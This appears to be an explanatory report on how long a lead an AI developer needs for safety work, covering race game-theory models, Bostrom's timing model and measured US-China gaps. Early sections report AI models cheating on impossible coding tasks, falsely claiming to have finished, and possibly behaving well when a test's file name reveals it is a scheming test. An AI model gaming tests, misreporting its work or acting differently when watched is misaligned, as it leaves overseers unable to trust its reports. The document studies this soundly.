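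AI can also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that stores a test for deceptive scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model under test might see the name and behave well because of it. A reviewer looking for statistical errors could easily miss this.

Combining the results is difficult too. Suppose a project has ten safety tests, and each has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if there is a 5% chance that they all rely on the same false assumption and miss the fault because of it, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%, and a thousand more tests of the same kind won't bring it below that. Copies of one AI have the same training and may have the same blind spots, so a thousand of them could be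 less useful for checking one another's work than a few people who think differently.

Results from present models partly support these worries. Bowkis and colleagues cite results from spring 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible programming tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Newer models cheat much less in some tests, but an unnoticed honest mistake would damage a safety assessment just as much.

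In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, automatic monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most involved rerunning an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, and the researchers reported none of the 39 as results. That's encouraging, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The researchers also expect safety to improve more slowly than capability on harder problems. A fault that appears only after an AI has worked for several days takes many long runs to study, while the faults in their experiment took less than an hour per attempt.

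### The case for a large speed-up

More capable AI could still make safety research far more productive. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could, in principle, compress months of human research into hours. They also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. As long as checking remains that much easier, a few people can supervise a lot of research.

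Both experiments used models that Anthropic has since surpassed, so they probably understate what agents can do today. The agents also needed little human guidance once they had a good score to aim for. If Anthropic's staff can write better tests with AI's help, agents will be able to do more of the safety work well. Wen and colleagues add that a general solution to the problem they studied, learning from a weaker teacher, would help people train AI for tasks they can't judge reliably.

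A leading project can also move computers and staff from capability research to safety research, as IFP recommends if automated AI research becomes dangerous. In Kwa's rough formula, research output grows with the 0.45 power of computing power, so tripling computing power makes research about 1.6 times as fast. Together with the speed-up of 1.8 from AI assistance, this would make safety research almost three times as fast. However, the exponent is a guess about capability research, and safety research may depend less on computing power.

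These arguments are strongest for faults that people already know how to measure. Suppose work on such faults takes up three quarters of a project's two years of safety work, and agents can do it 50 times as fast. That part would take about 11 days. If nothing can speed up the remaining quarter, it would still take six months, and it would include the questions that Bowkis and colleagues consider most dangerous to get wrong. Agents can therefore save a project a great deal of time without reducing the required lead to weeks.

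### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Yudkowsky and Soares think that time is not the main problem. In *How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity could probably align a superintelligence if it had a hundred years and unlimited retries. They expect that people who had three hundred years, but no chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically more intelligent, would probably settle on a wrong answer.

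They compare this with astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth. The mistake did not kill them, and Galileo later saw through his telescope that moons were circling Jupiter. A similar mistake about a superintelligence might become obvious only when the AI was already destroying humanity.

Faster research might only lead a project to the wrong answer sooner. Bowkis and colleagues agree that alignment researchers have no safe way to learn from their worst mistakes, but they consider how people might train AI to do difficult research reliably the first time. One hope is that each generation of AI can help make the next one safe, if the next is only slightly more capable.

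Galileo could learn from Earth that the old theory of astronomy was wrong because he had a better instrument. Tools that reveal what an AI is trying to do might likewise expose a false theory of alignment before the AI is powerful enough to cause a disaster. Weaker models can also provide some evidence, because many of their faults are harmless enough to study and correct. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such evidence will still hold for a far more intelligent AI. If they are right, extra months are useful mainly for finding a test that would show in time that the evidence no longer holds, and a project without such a test should not switch its AI on, however long its lead.

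## Game-theory models of the race

A lead makes a project safer only if the project uses it for safety work. A leader could instead use the time to make its AI more capable and move further ahead. Researchers have studied this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

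### Racing to the precipice

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for total safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

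A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind whose AI works, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety s. To win, the follower has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is slightly less than s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore has no reason to overtake the leader as long as

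(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, and s can't be more than 1, so

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

Armstrong and colleagues give this result, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses the same formula.

If the gap is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The follower could win only by reducing its own safety level below 0.2, but it already expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if the leader wins. If e is 1, the leader chooses s = 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

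In this model the leader spends its whole lead on safety, and the danger comes from the lead being too short. With e = 1, the leader needs a gap of 1 to be completely safe, because complete safety uses up that much of its lead. This matches the formula W/m + V ≤ L when V is zero. With e = 0.5, the leader needs only half that gap, because the follower also fears a disaster and won't take every risk to win. The earlier formula assumes the rival ignores the danger, so it may overstate the lead a project needs against a more cautious rival.

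The leader uses its lead this way because it has nothing else to gain from it. In the model, a success is worth 1 whether it comes early or late, and the leader, unlike a real company, earns no extra profit from a more capable AI.

Bova and colleagues studied one way to reduce enmity, a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If every team pledges half the prize to causes that all of them value as much as their own success, an enmity of 1 falls to 0.5. In the example, this lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60% without any change in the lead. The clause helps less if the teams care less about the causes. The teams must also trust the winner to pay, though it may by then be powerful enough to refuse.

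### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum µ. When µ is large, differences in capability matter more than the time a team can save by taking risks. They compared three cases that differ in how much the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
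|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. When everyone's capability is public, the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). Going from two teams to five halves that gap, so the winner has less room for safety.

Surprisingly, the race is always safest when nobody knows anyone's capability. A team that knows nothing has to choose a level of safety that makes sense on average, while a team that discovers a close rival has a reason to take more risks.

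The rest of the pattern has exceptions. When enmity and µ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. More teams can also reduce the danger if each knows only its own capability and µ is high. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

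Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, build trust and, in some situations, keep their capabilities secret. They admitted that secrecy can make trust harder to build.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that more firms make the race riskier. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total resources, the industry puts more of those resources into speed.

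Giving each firm more resources always brings general AI sooner, but the effect on risk depends on how many firms compete. According to an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the researchers work, extra resources can improve safety when there are few competitors, because firms spend some of the extra on precautions. A well-funded leader might therefore spend its money quite differently with one rival than with ten.

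### Racing towards an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect general AI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it raced, so it might as well try to win.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out a similar argument for two countries that are ready to deploy general AI. Let A be the value of the AI to the country that deploys it first, p the chance that it is aligned, D the cost of a catastrophe to each country and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything, the expected payoffs are

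first country: pA − (1 − p)D − I

other country: −(1 − p)D

Both countries face the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − p)D, so it cancels out when a country compares going first with going second. The country prefers to go first whenever pA is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose p is 0.5, I is 1 and D is 20. A country would rather go first if the AI is worth more than 2, but it expects to gain from deployment only if the AI is worth more than 22. If the AI is worth 10, the country that goes first expects to lose 6 and the other expects to lose 10. Both would be better off if neither deployed. Tan calls the range between 2 and 22 the "suicide region". If D doubles to 40, the top of the range rises to 42, so a worse catastrophe creates more situations in which countries race towards an expected loss.

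Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war therefore counts only against striking first, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

Tan's result depends on the assumption that if one country holds back, the other will deploy at once and be just as likely to cause a catastrophe. But a project whose nearest rival needs another year can wait several months without letting the rival go first, and use that time to raise p. The suicide region therefore describes a race in which nobody has a lead, or in which the leader has used it up. Tan also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which countries decide before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

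A project that thinks it is safer than its rival has even more reason to hurry. Suppose it puts its own chance of success at 50% and the rival's at 40%. With D = 20, going first reduces its expected loss from catastrophe by 2, which is more than the deployment cost of 1, so it would deploy even an AI that was worth nothing to it. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Going first is safer if the project is right about its rival, but both projects may believe they are the safer one, and then each hurries because it fears the other.

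Sharing the prize helps here too. In the example with A, p, D and I, the suicide region disappears if the country that goes second receives about 48% of the AI's value. The countries may struggle to agree on such a large share, and a country that has just gained overwhelming power may not honor the agreement.

### When a leader would pause

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms change their speed at any time instead of choosing a level of safety once. Two firms each develop AI at a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of alignment research and institutions, rises at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no risk of disaster. Once it is above the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits could happen at any moment, and the hazard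 rate may increase as the firm gets further above the threshold.

A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's does. Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of racing as an effective hazard, which is simply the hazard rate if that rate is the same everywhere above the threshold. They found two cutoffs:

(1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If the effective hazard is below 0.5, the firms can't sustain pacing, meaning keeping level with the safety threshold. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are possible equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but constant racing is not. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so firms can sustain pacing at a much lower effective hazard.

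In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind always races. The leader may pause above the threshold or move along it until the follower catches up, after which they pace together. The leader gives up its entire lead in return for a safer future. But if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by pausing and its existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime.

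Whether a pause is worthwhile also depends on what the leader expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which the leader starts on the safety threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. If the rival will slow down once it catches up, the leader does best to pace. If the rival will race regardless, racing immediately is worth 0.3448 to the leader and pacing until the rival catches up is worth 0.3396, so a leader that maximizes profit will race even though it gains only about 1.5%.

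People in an experiment behaved somewhat like the firms in this model. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and that players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. This suggests that a leader has to worry about rivals taking more risks because they are behind, but that its own restraint may influence them. However, the players had far less at stake than AI companies do.

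Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Suppose the firms are pacing at half speed and each sees the other's new models only six months after they exist. A firm that secretly races for those six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react. If the danger is moderate, the firms can sustain pacing only when this delay is short enough. If the danger is high, they have no incentive to race secretly even when the delay is long.

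Armstrong and colleagues found that information usually increases the danger, while Fudenberg and Koh found that secrecy increases it. The models differ in what teams can do with the information. In the 2013 model, each team chooses its safety once, so a team that learns a rival is close can only take more or fewer risks. In the 2026 model, a firm can respond when a rival speeds up, and the prospect of that response discourages the rival from speeding up. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a use for outside evaluators, such as METR, that track unreleased models.

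The model's treatment of secrecy may be too optimistic, because an unreleased AI in it creates neither profits nor danger. A misaligned AI could cause a disaster while it is still inside the company that built it. The safety threshold also rises at the same speed whatever the firms do, so a leader can wait for safety research to advance but can't speed it up by moving its own staff and computers into it.

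### Gan's estimate in months

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three identical laboratories and gives results in months. The laboratories start with an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and race to build one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each uses 5% of its computing power for safety and divides the rest between serving customers and research on more capable AI. More safety knowledge lowers the hazard rate, so slower progress can be safer. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the future profits of all three.

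| Situation | Share of computing power for capability research | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Arriving early doesn't help to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if that month makes development sufficiently safer. Gan measures this with the cumulative hazard H, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e is the mathematical constant 2.718 rather than enmity. The month must lower H by at least

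Nr + κ(N − 1)π

N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With N = 3, r = 0.0025, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the total is about 0.083. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0025, because none of them loses the prize by slowing down and they count the danger to all three.

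One careful laboratory can't achieve nearly as much alone. In Gan's example, if it cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues likewise found that rivals should respond to a credible commitment by slowing down, but the response in Gan's example is too small to replace a rule that binds every laboratory.

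More money for safety doesn't remove the incentive to race either. If every laboratory uses 25% of its computing power for safety, the racing laboratories put the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is about 54%. Under a common rule it would be about 4%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, to slow the race. At most, Gan expects it to lower risk by improving safety work.

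If every laboratory published its capability research immediately, however, none could get ahead, which would protect against careless rivals. The laboratories would also slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But the model leaves out laboratories in other countries, which could read the research too.

Gan took the assumptions of 18 months and 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research and chose κ to produce that result, so the model can't establish that laboratories race this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize explains less of the difference.

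The extremely slow pace under a common rule also depends on two doubtful assumptions. Laboratories in the model don't count the money they earn from customers along the way, and their computing power doubles every six months whatever they do. After 69 months they would have about 2,900 times as much as at the start, so they could finish using only 0.06% of it. If investors stopped paying for new computers during a long slowdown, the work would take much longer.

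### Why the models don't give a lead in months

Armstrong and colleagues measure capability in units of safety. A gap of 0.2 is equivalent to a fifth of the extra time needed for total safety, which would be about ten weeks if total safety takes one extra year and two years if it takes ten. With e = 1, the chance of disaster is 80% in both cases. Converting the model's required lead into months therefore requires knowing how long the safety work takes.

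The model also assumes that every bit of safety work reduces the danger by the same amount. If a project's AI stays unsafe until the last step is done, completing a fifth of the work may achieve nothing. The leader in the example would then face almost certain disaster instead of an 80% chance of it.

Gan's model measures time in calendar months, but all three laboratories start level. It estimates the commercial value of a lead: a laboratory one year ahead of two equal rivals would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, instead of one in three. It doesn't model how a leader would decide how much of that year to spend on safety. If Gan assumes that the race takes 36 months instead of 18, and adjusts the model to fit, the time under a common rule rises from 69 months to 84.

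Fudenberg and Koh include a leader's decision, but nobody has measured α, β or the hazard rate for real AI companies. Even exact measurements might not be enough to predict what a leader would do. In the middle range, where racing and pacing are both equilibria, two leaders with the same lead and the same information about the danger could make opposite choices because they expect different behavior from their rivals.

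## Models of how much safety a delay buys

A project's lead sets how long it can delay before its rivals catch up. How much safer the project can become in that time depends mostly on safety productivity, which is how much a month of safety research lowers the danger.

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator could guarantee both a risk ceiling, which limits the danger of catastrophe in any month, and a development deadline, which limits how late AI may reach any level of ability. The deadline represents a laboratory's lead, because a rival could overtake a laboratory that slows down by more than its lead.

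### Safety knowledge and two kinds of danger

Like Gan's model of three racing laboratories, this model covers the period from AI that automates engineering to AI that surpasses human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, and the laboratory uses 45% of its computing power to serve customers, 50% to research more capable AI and 5% to research safety. Computing power again doubles every six months.

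Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which makes every later model less dangerous. The hazard rate, or the chance per month of a catastrophe that has not happened yet, is

(h + kv) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard, the danger of keeping a model of a given ability in operation for a month. k is the step hazard, the danger of each unit of progress towards a stronger model, and v is the speed of that progress. Adding about 0.69 to S halves both dangers.

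In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate over time, from step risks, which come from making a transition. A laboratory that develops AI more slowly faces the same total step risk but is exposed to state risk for longer. In Gan's example, a rule cuts capability research to 7.7% of computing power, which delays the final AI by a year. If safety research achieves nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Slowing down in this way helps only if the laboratory learns enough in the extra time to offset the added state risk.

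Three quarters of the total danger falls in the last three months. At full speed, the hazard rate rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.20 a month, and a full month at that final rate would bring a 70% chance of catastrophe.

### The lead that a risk ceiling requires

Gan sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each, and allows 12 months of delay. The central calculation has five steps:

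1. Without any safety knowledge, operating the final AI would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard about 5.8 times.
3. If the laboratory put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take about 2.9 months. Before rounding, the total comes to 17.2 months.
4. The laboratory has 30 months, made up of 18 months of normal development and 12 months of delay.
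5. Safety research must therefore be at least 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as Gan's central estimate.

The same arithmetic gives a minimum lead for any level of productivity. If a is productivity as a fraction of the central estimate, the lead in months must be at least

17.2/a − 18

| Safety productivity (a) | Months of safety research needed | Minimum lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.2 | None |
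| 0.57 | 30 | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 34.4 | 16.4 months |
| 0.25 | 68.8 | 50.8 months |

The required lead grows quickly once the work no longer fits into the normal 18 months. It more than triples when productivity falls from half the central estimate to a quarter. Making the final AI twice as dangerous has a much smaller effect, because it requires only one more halving of the risk. That takes 2.9 months at the central productivity estimate and 5.9 months at half that estimate.

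A real policy would need more time than these minimums. Gan simulated a rule under which the laboratory develops AI at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, then slows down and moves the freed computing power into safety research. At half the estimated productivity, this rule needs a lead of 32.8 months instead of 16.4, because the laboratory starts most of its extra safety research late and never stops serving customers. If the hazards are rescaled so that full-speed development still has a 75% chance of catastrophe, the rule needs 25 months.

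The ceiling also protects less than it seems to, because the risk accumulates every month. A hazard rate of 0.0492 a month for 30 months adds up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. With the rescaled hazards and a quarter of the estimated productivity, the rule causes 52 months of delay and makes a catastrophe 20 percentage points more likely than going at full speed, because the laboratory spends so long operating dangerous models.

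### Learning first and developing later

Gan's main policy, "learn-then-replay", avoids this by putting the safety research first. For 12 months the laboratory stops work on more capable AI, serves no customers and puts all its computing power into safety. It then follows the full-speed path exactly a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep the original pace with an eighth of it instead of half. It puts the other seven eighths into safety.

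This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the central estimate. The figure of 0.57 is necessary but not sufficient, because it assumes that the laboratory spends all its computing power on safety for the whole 30 months, and then nobody would build the final AI. It also leaves out step hazard. A laboratory that reaches the final level at full pace faces as much step hazard as state hazard in Gan's scenario, so it needs one more halving. That adds 17% to the knowledge required, and the computing power used for development adds about 3% to the productivity required:

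0.57 × 1.17 × 1.03 ≈ 0.69

Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan has neither found a policy that works nor proved that none exists.

At the central estimate, the policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development. At a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8% chance. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. The five-year loss is no larger because most of that value comes from the much better AI of the later years.

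If a regulator could rule out any productivity below the central estimate, a version of the plan that loses less value would be enough. The laboratory would spend 7.5 months on safety alone and then use 39% of its computing power for customers. This would reduce five-year value by 4.1%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8%. But a laboratory that goes back to spending only 5% on safety after its first year would need a productivity of 1.08, slightly more than Gan's estimate.

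A real company might not survive 30 months without customers. The policy also depends on early knowledge still applying to later models. If half of that knowledge stops being useful as AI becomes more capable, the required productivity rises from 0.69 to 1.07. This is a serious weakness because OpenAI expects that safety evidence from one generation of models may not be enough for the next.

A project might therefore prefer to save its lead for later, when it can study stronger models. To compare the dates, Gan calculates the value of a short pause as

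mA − w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the total hazard still to come and w is the monthly hazard of keeping the present model running. At the start, with the usual 5% of computing power for safety, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The value turns negative after month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect.

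Waiting can still be the better choice. If safety research becomes three times as productive during development and half of early knowledge stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is month 9.2. But the chance of catastrophe is then 27%, only slightly below the 30% for an immediate pause. A late pause also can't undo an earlier breach of the ceiling.

### Judgments behind the numbers

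As in the model of the race, Gan's inputs are mostly judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group also judged that a strict safety regime would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause and works backwards from that drop to find how productive safety research would have to be.

A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a year of research reduces that to 0.493. The pause itself adds 0.018, for a total of 0.511, which corresponds to a 40% chance. The central estimate of 8.3% a month is therefore the forecasters' opinion expressed as a monthly rate.

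Gan also chose the ceiling so that the simulated rule would use exactly 12 months of delay at the central estimate. The factor of 57 depends on that choice, so the model can't establish that a 12-month lead is enough. Changing some of the other inputs makes less difference. When Gan refits the model with full-speed development taking 36 months instead of 18, the minimum productivity falls only from 0.57 to 0.50.

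Nobody has measured safety productivity in units of hazard. Kutasov and colleagues used training to reduce misbehavior in their tests from 22% to about 1%, more than four halvings. But they tested present models, and nobody knows how far the same training would lower the chance of catastrophe from a much more capable AI. A measurement in units of hazard would be very useful because, in Gan's scenario, a regulator who could rule out productivity below 0.69 could make both promises, but no policy would let a regulator make both without ruling out 0.5.

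### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

Gan counts the services that customers lose during a delay, but not the people who die while waiting for better medicine. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) focuses on those deaths. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom expects a well-aligned superintelligence to cure most of what kills them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

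Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, which is what the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds would give. If the choice is between launching now and never, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the chance that the AI kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%.

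A project can also wait while safety improves. Let p be the initial chance of catastrophe and r the rate at which safety research lowers it. The yearly death rate is m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The wait that maximizes life expectancy is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Bostrom's results include the following.

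| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety research is very productive, the project finishes quickly. The model often recommends launching at once when the research is very unproductive, because people die during the wait and it adds little safety. By the same formula, the wait ends when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), which is about 3% if safety research halves the risk each year, but 69% if it lowers the risk by only 1% a year.

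Gan's model and Bostrom's have opposite implications when safety research is unproductive. Gan holds the acceptable danger fixed, so harder safety work always requires a longer lead. Bostrom lets the acceptable danger rise when safety is harder to achieve. Gan's conclusion therefore depends on the project having a fixed limit on the risk it will accept.

A short lead may not be enough even after accounting for the downsides of delay. Gan's central estimate amounts to lowering the hazard by about 64% a year. With that rate and an initial risk of 75%, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of about 3.4 years, more than three times the 12 months in Gan's scenario.

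The results also change with people's preferences. If they value each later year 3% less than the one before, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years. If they also expect life after superintelligence to be twice as good, the wait falls to zero.

In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once a project has the actual AI to study. In one scenario, general AI is five years away. After it arrives, risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, by 25% a year for the next year, and much more slowly after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. Bostrom therefore advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing general AI quickly and then pausing briefly before deploying it widely.

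In Gan's baseline, it is better to pause at the beginning instead, because an advanced model is dangerous even when its developers are not improving it. Bostrom's basic model treats an unlaunched AI as harmless. When he doubles the death rate during the pause to allow for a more dangerous world, the best pause in the same scenario falls from nine months to less than four. A late pause is therefore attractive only if the project can keep its AI from escaping or causing other harm while studying it.

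Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to pause is for the leading developer to use up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a rival catches up. He warns that other pauses could push development into secret military programs or turn into a permanent ban. He also says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

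In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström worries that policymakers will treat Bostrom's calculation as a recommendation anyway. He objects that it leaves out future generations and most of what living people want. He expects that few people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone dying in exchange for a thousand-year life. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and Bostrom doesn't discuss consent.

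Bostrom considered people who would wait for their grandchildren's sake. He thought others would want to hurry for their parents' sake, so the two might roughly cancel out. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he added that he sees the focus on existing people as part of a more plausible moral view and does not endorse it as a complete one.

Another reader in that discussion pointed out that the model includes long life, ordinary life and death, but no outcome worse than death. If a few powerful people controlled the AI, they might keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Including such outcomes would generally strengthen the case for waiting if the extra time made them less likely.

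Concern for future generations changes the model's results most. One commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for those who come later. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait cuts life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%.

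Someone who cares only about humanity's survival would wait even longer, because the relevant downside of delay is then the chance that humanity dies out from another cause. If that chance is 0.1% a year until a successful launch and zero afterwards, Bostrom's formula gives a wait of 29 years, by which time the risk from AI is just under 1%.

The earlier *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) also weighs the danger of waiting against the danger of launching. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and concluded that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more risk. A selfish leader might therefore launch before using up its lead. In Bostrom's example with a 20% risk and 10% yearly progress, a leader with a one-year lead would launch after eight months, so a longer lead would not make anyone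 safer.

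## How large leads have been in practice

In 2026, most estimates of the American lead over China in AI were between four and nine months, and the leading American companies were closer to one another than that. These are estimates of L in the formula for the required margin, although they concern the abilities of current models, not general AI.

### How researchers estimate a lead

Researchers usually measure a lead by finding when the leader first had a model as good as the rival's newest one. The result depends heavily on how they compare the models. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and rated its coding ability between those of two Anthropic models, one two months old and the other less than three weeks old. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found a gap of 3.4 months.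 The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests and reported an even longer gap in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Comparison | Equally good American model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own view of its coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI's cybersecurity tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
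| CAISI's tests overall | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

Developers can report only the tests their models do well on, and they can train for public tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek published results showing its V4 model to be about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) chose its tests in advance, included some that it keeps private, and estimated that V4 was about eight months behind American models.

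To combine tests of different subjects, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

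News reports often give the gap as a percentage difference in test scores, which can't be converted directly into months. Caixin Global (2026) reported in April that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 9% in May and 3% in October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Scores get closer together as models approach the top of a test, even if the weaker model is still as many months behind. In CAISI's tests, V4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90% and 91% on a well-known set of science questions, but 44% and 60% on a private test of rewriting programs in another language.

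The measured size of a lead also depends on the rule for deciding when a rival has caught up. Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones on its capability index. From January to May 2026, the open models were four months behind on average. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up if it had at least a 5% chance of being the better one, given the random variation in test results. When Epoch instead required its best estimate of the open model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the gap grew to six months. The open models scored 8 points lower on average. Epoch also found that the best models gain about 14 points a year, so 8 points is about seven months of progress.

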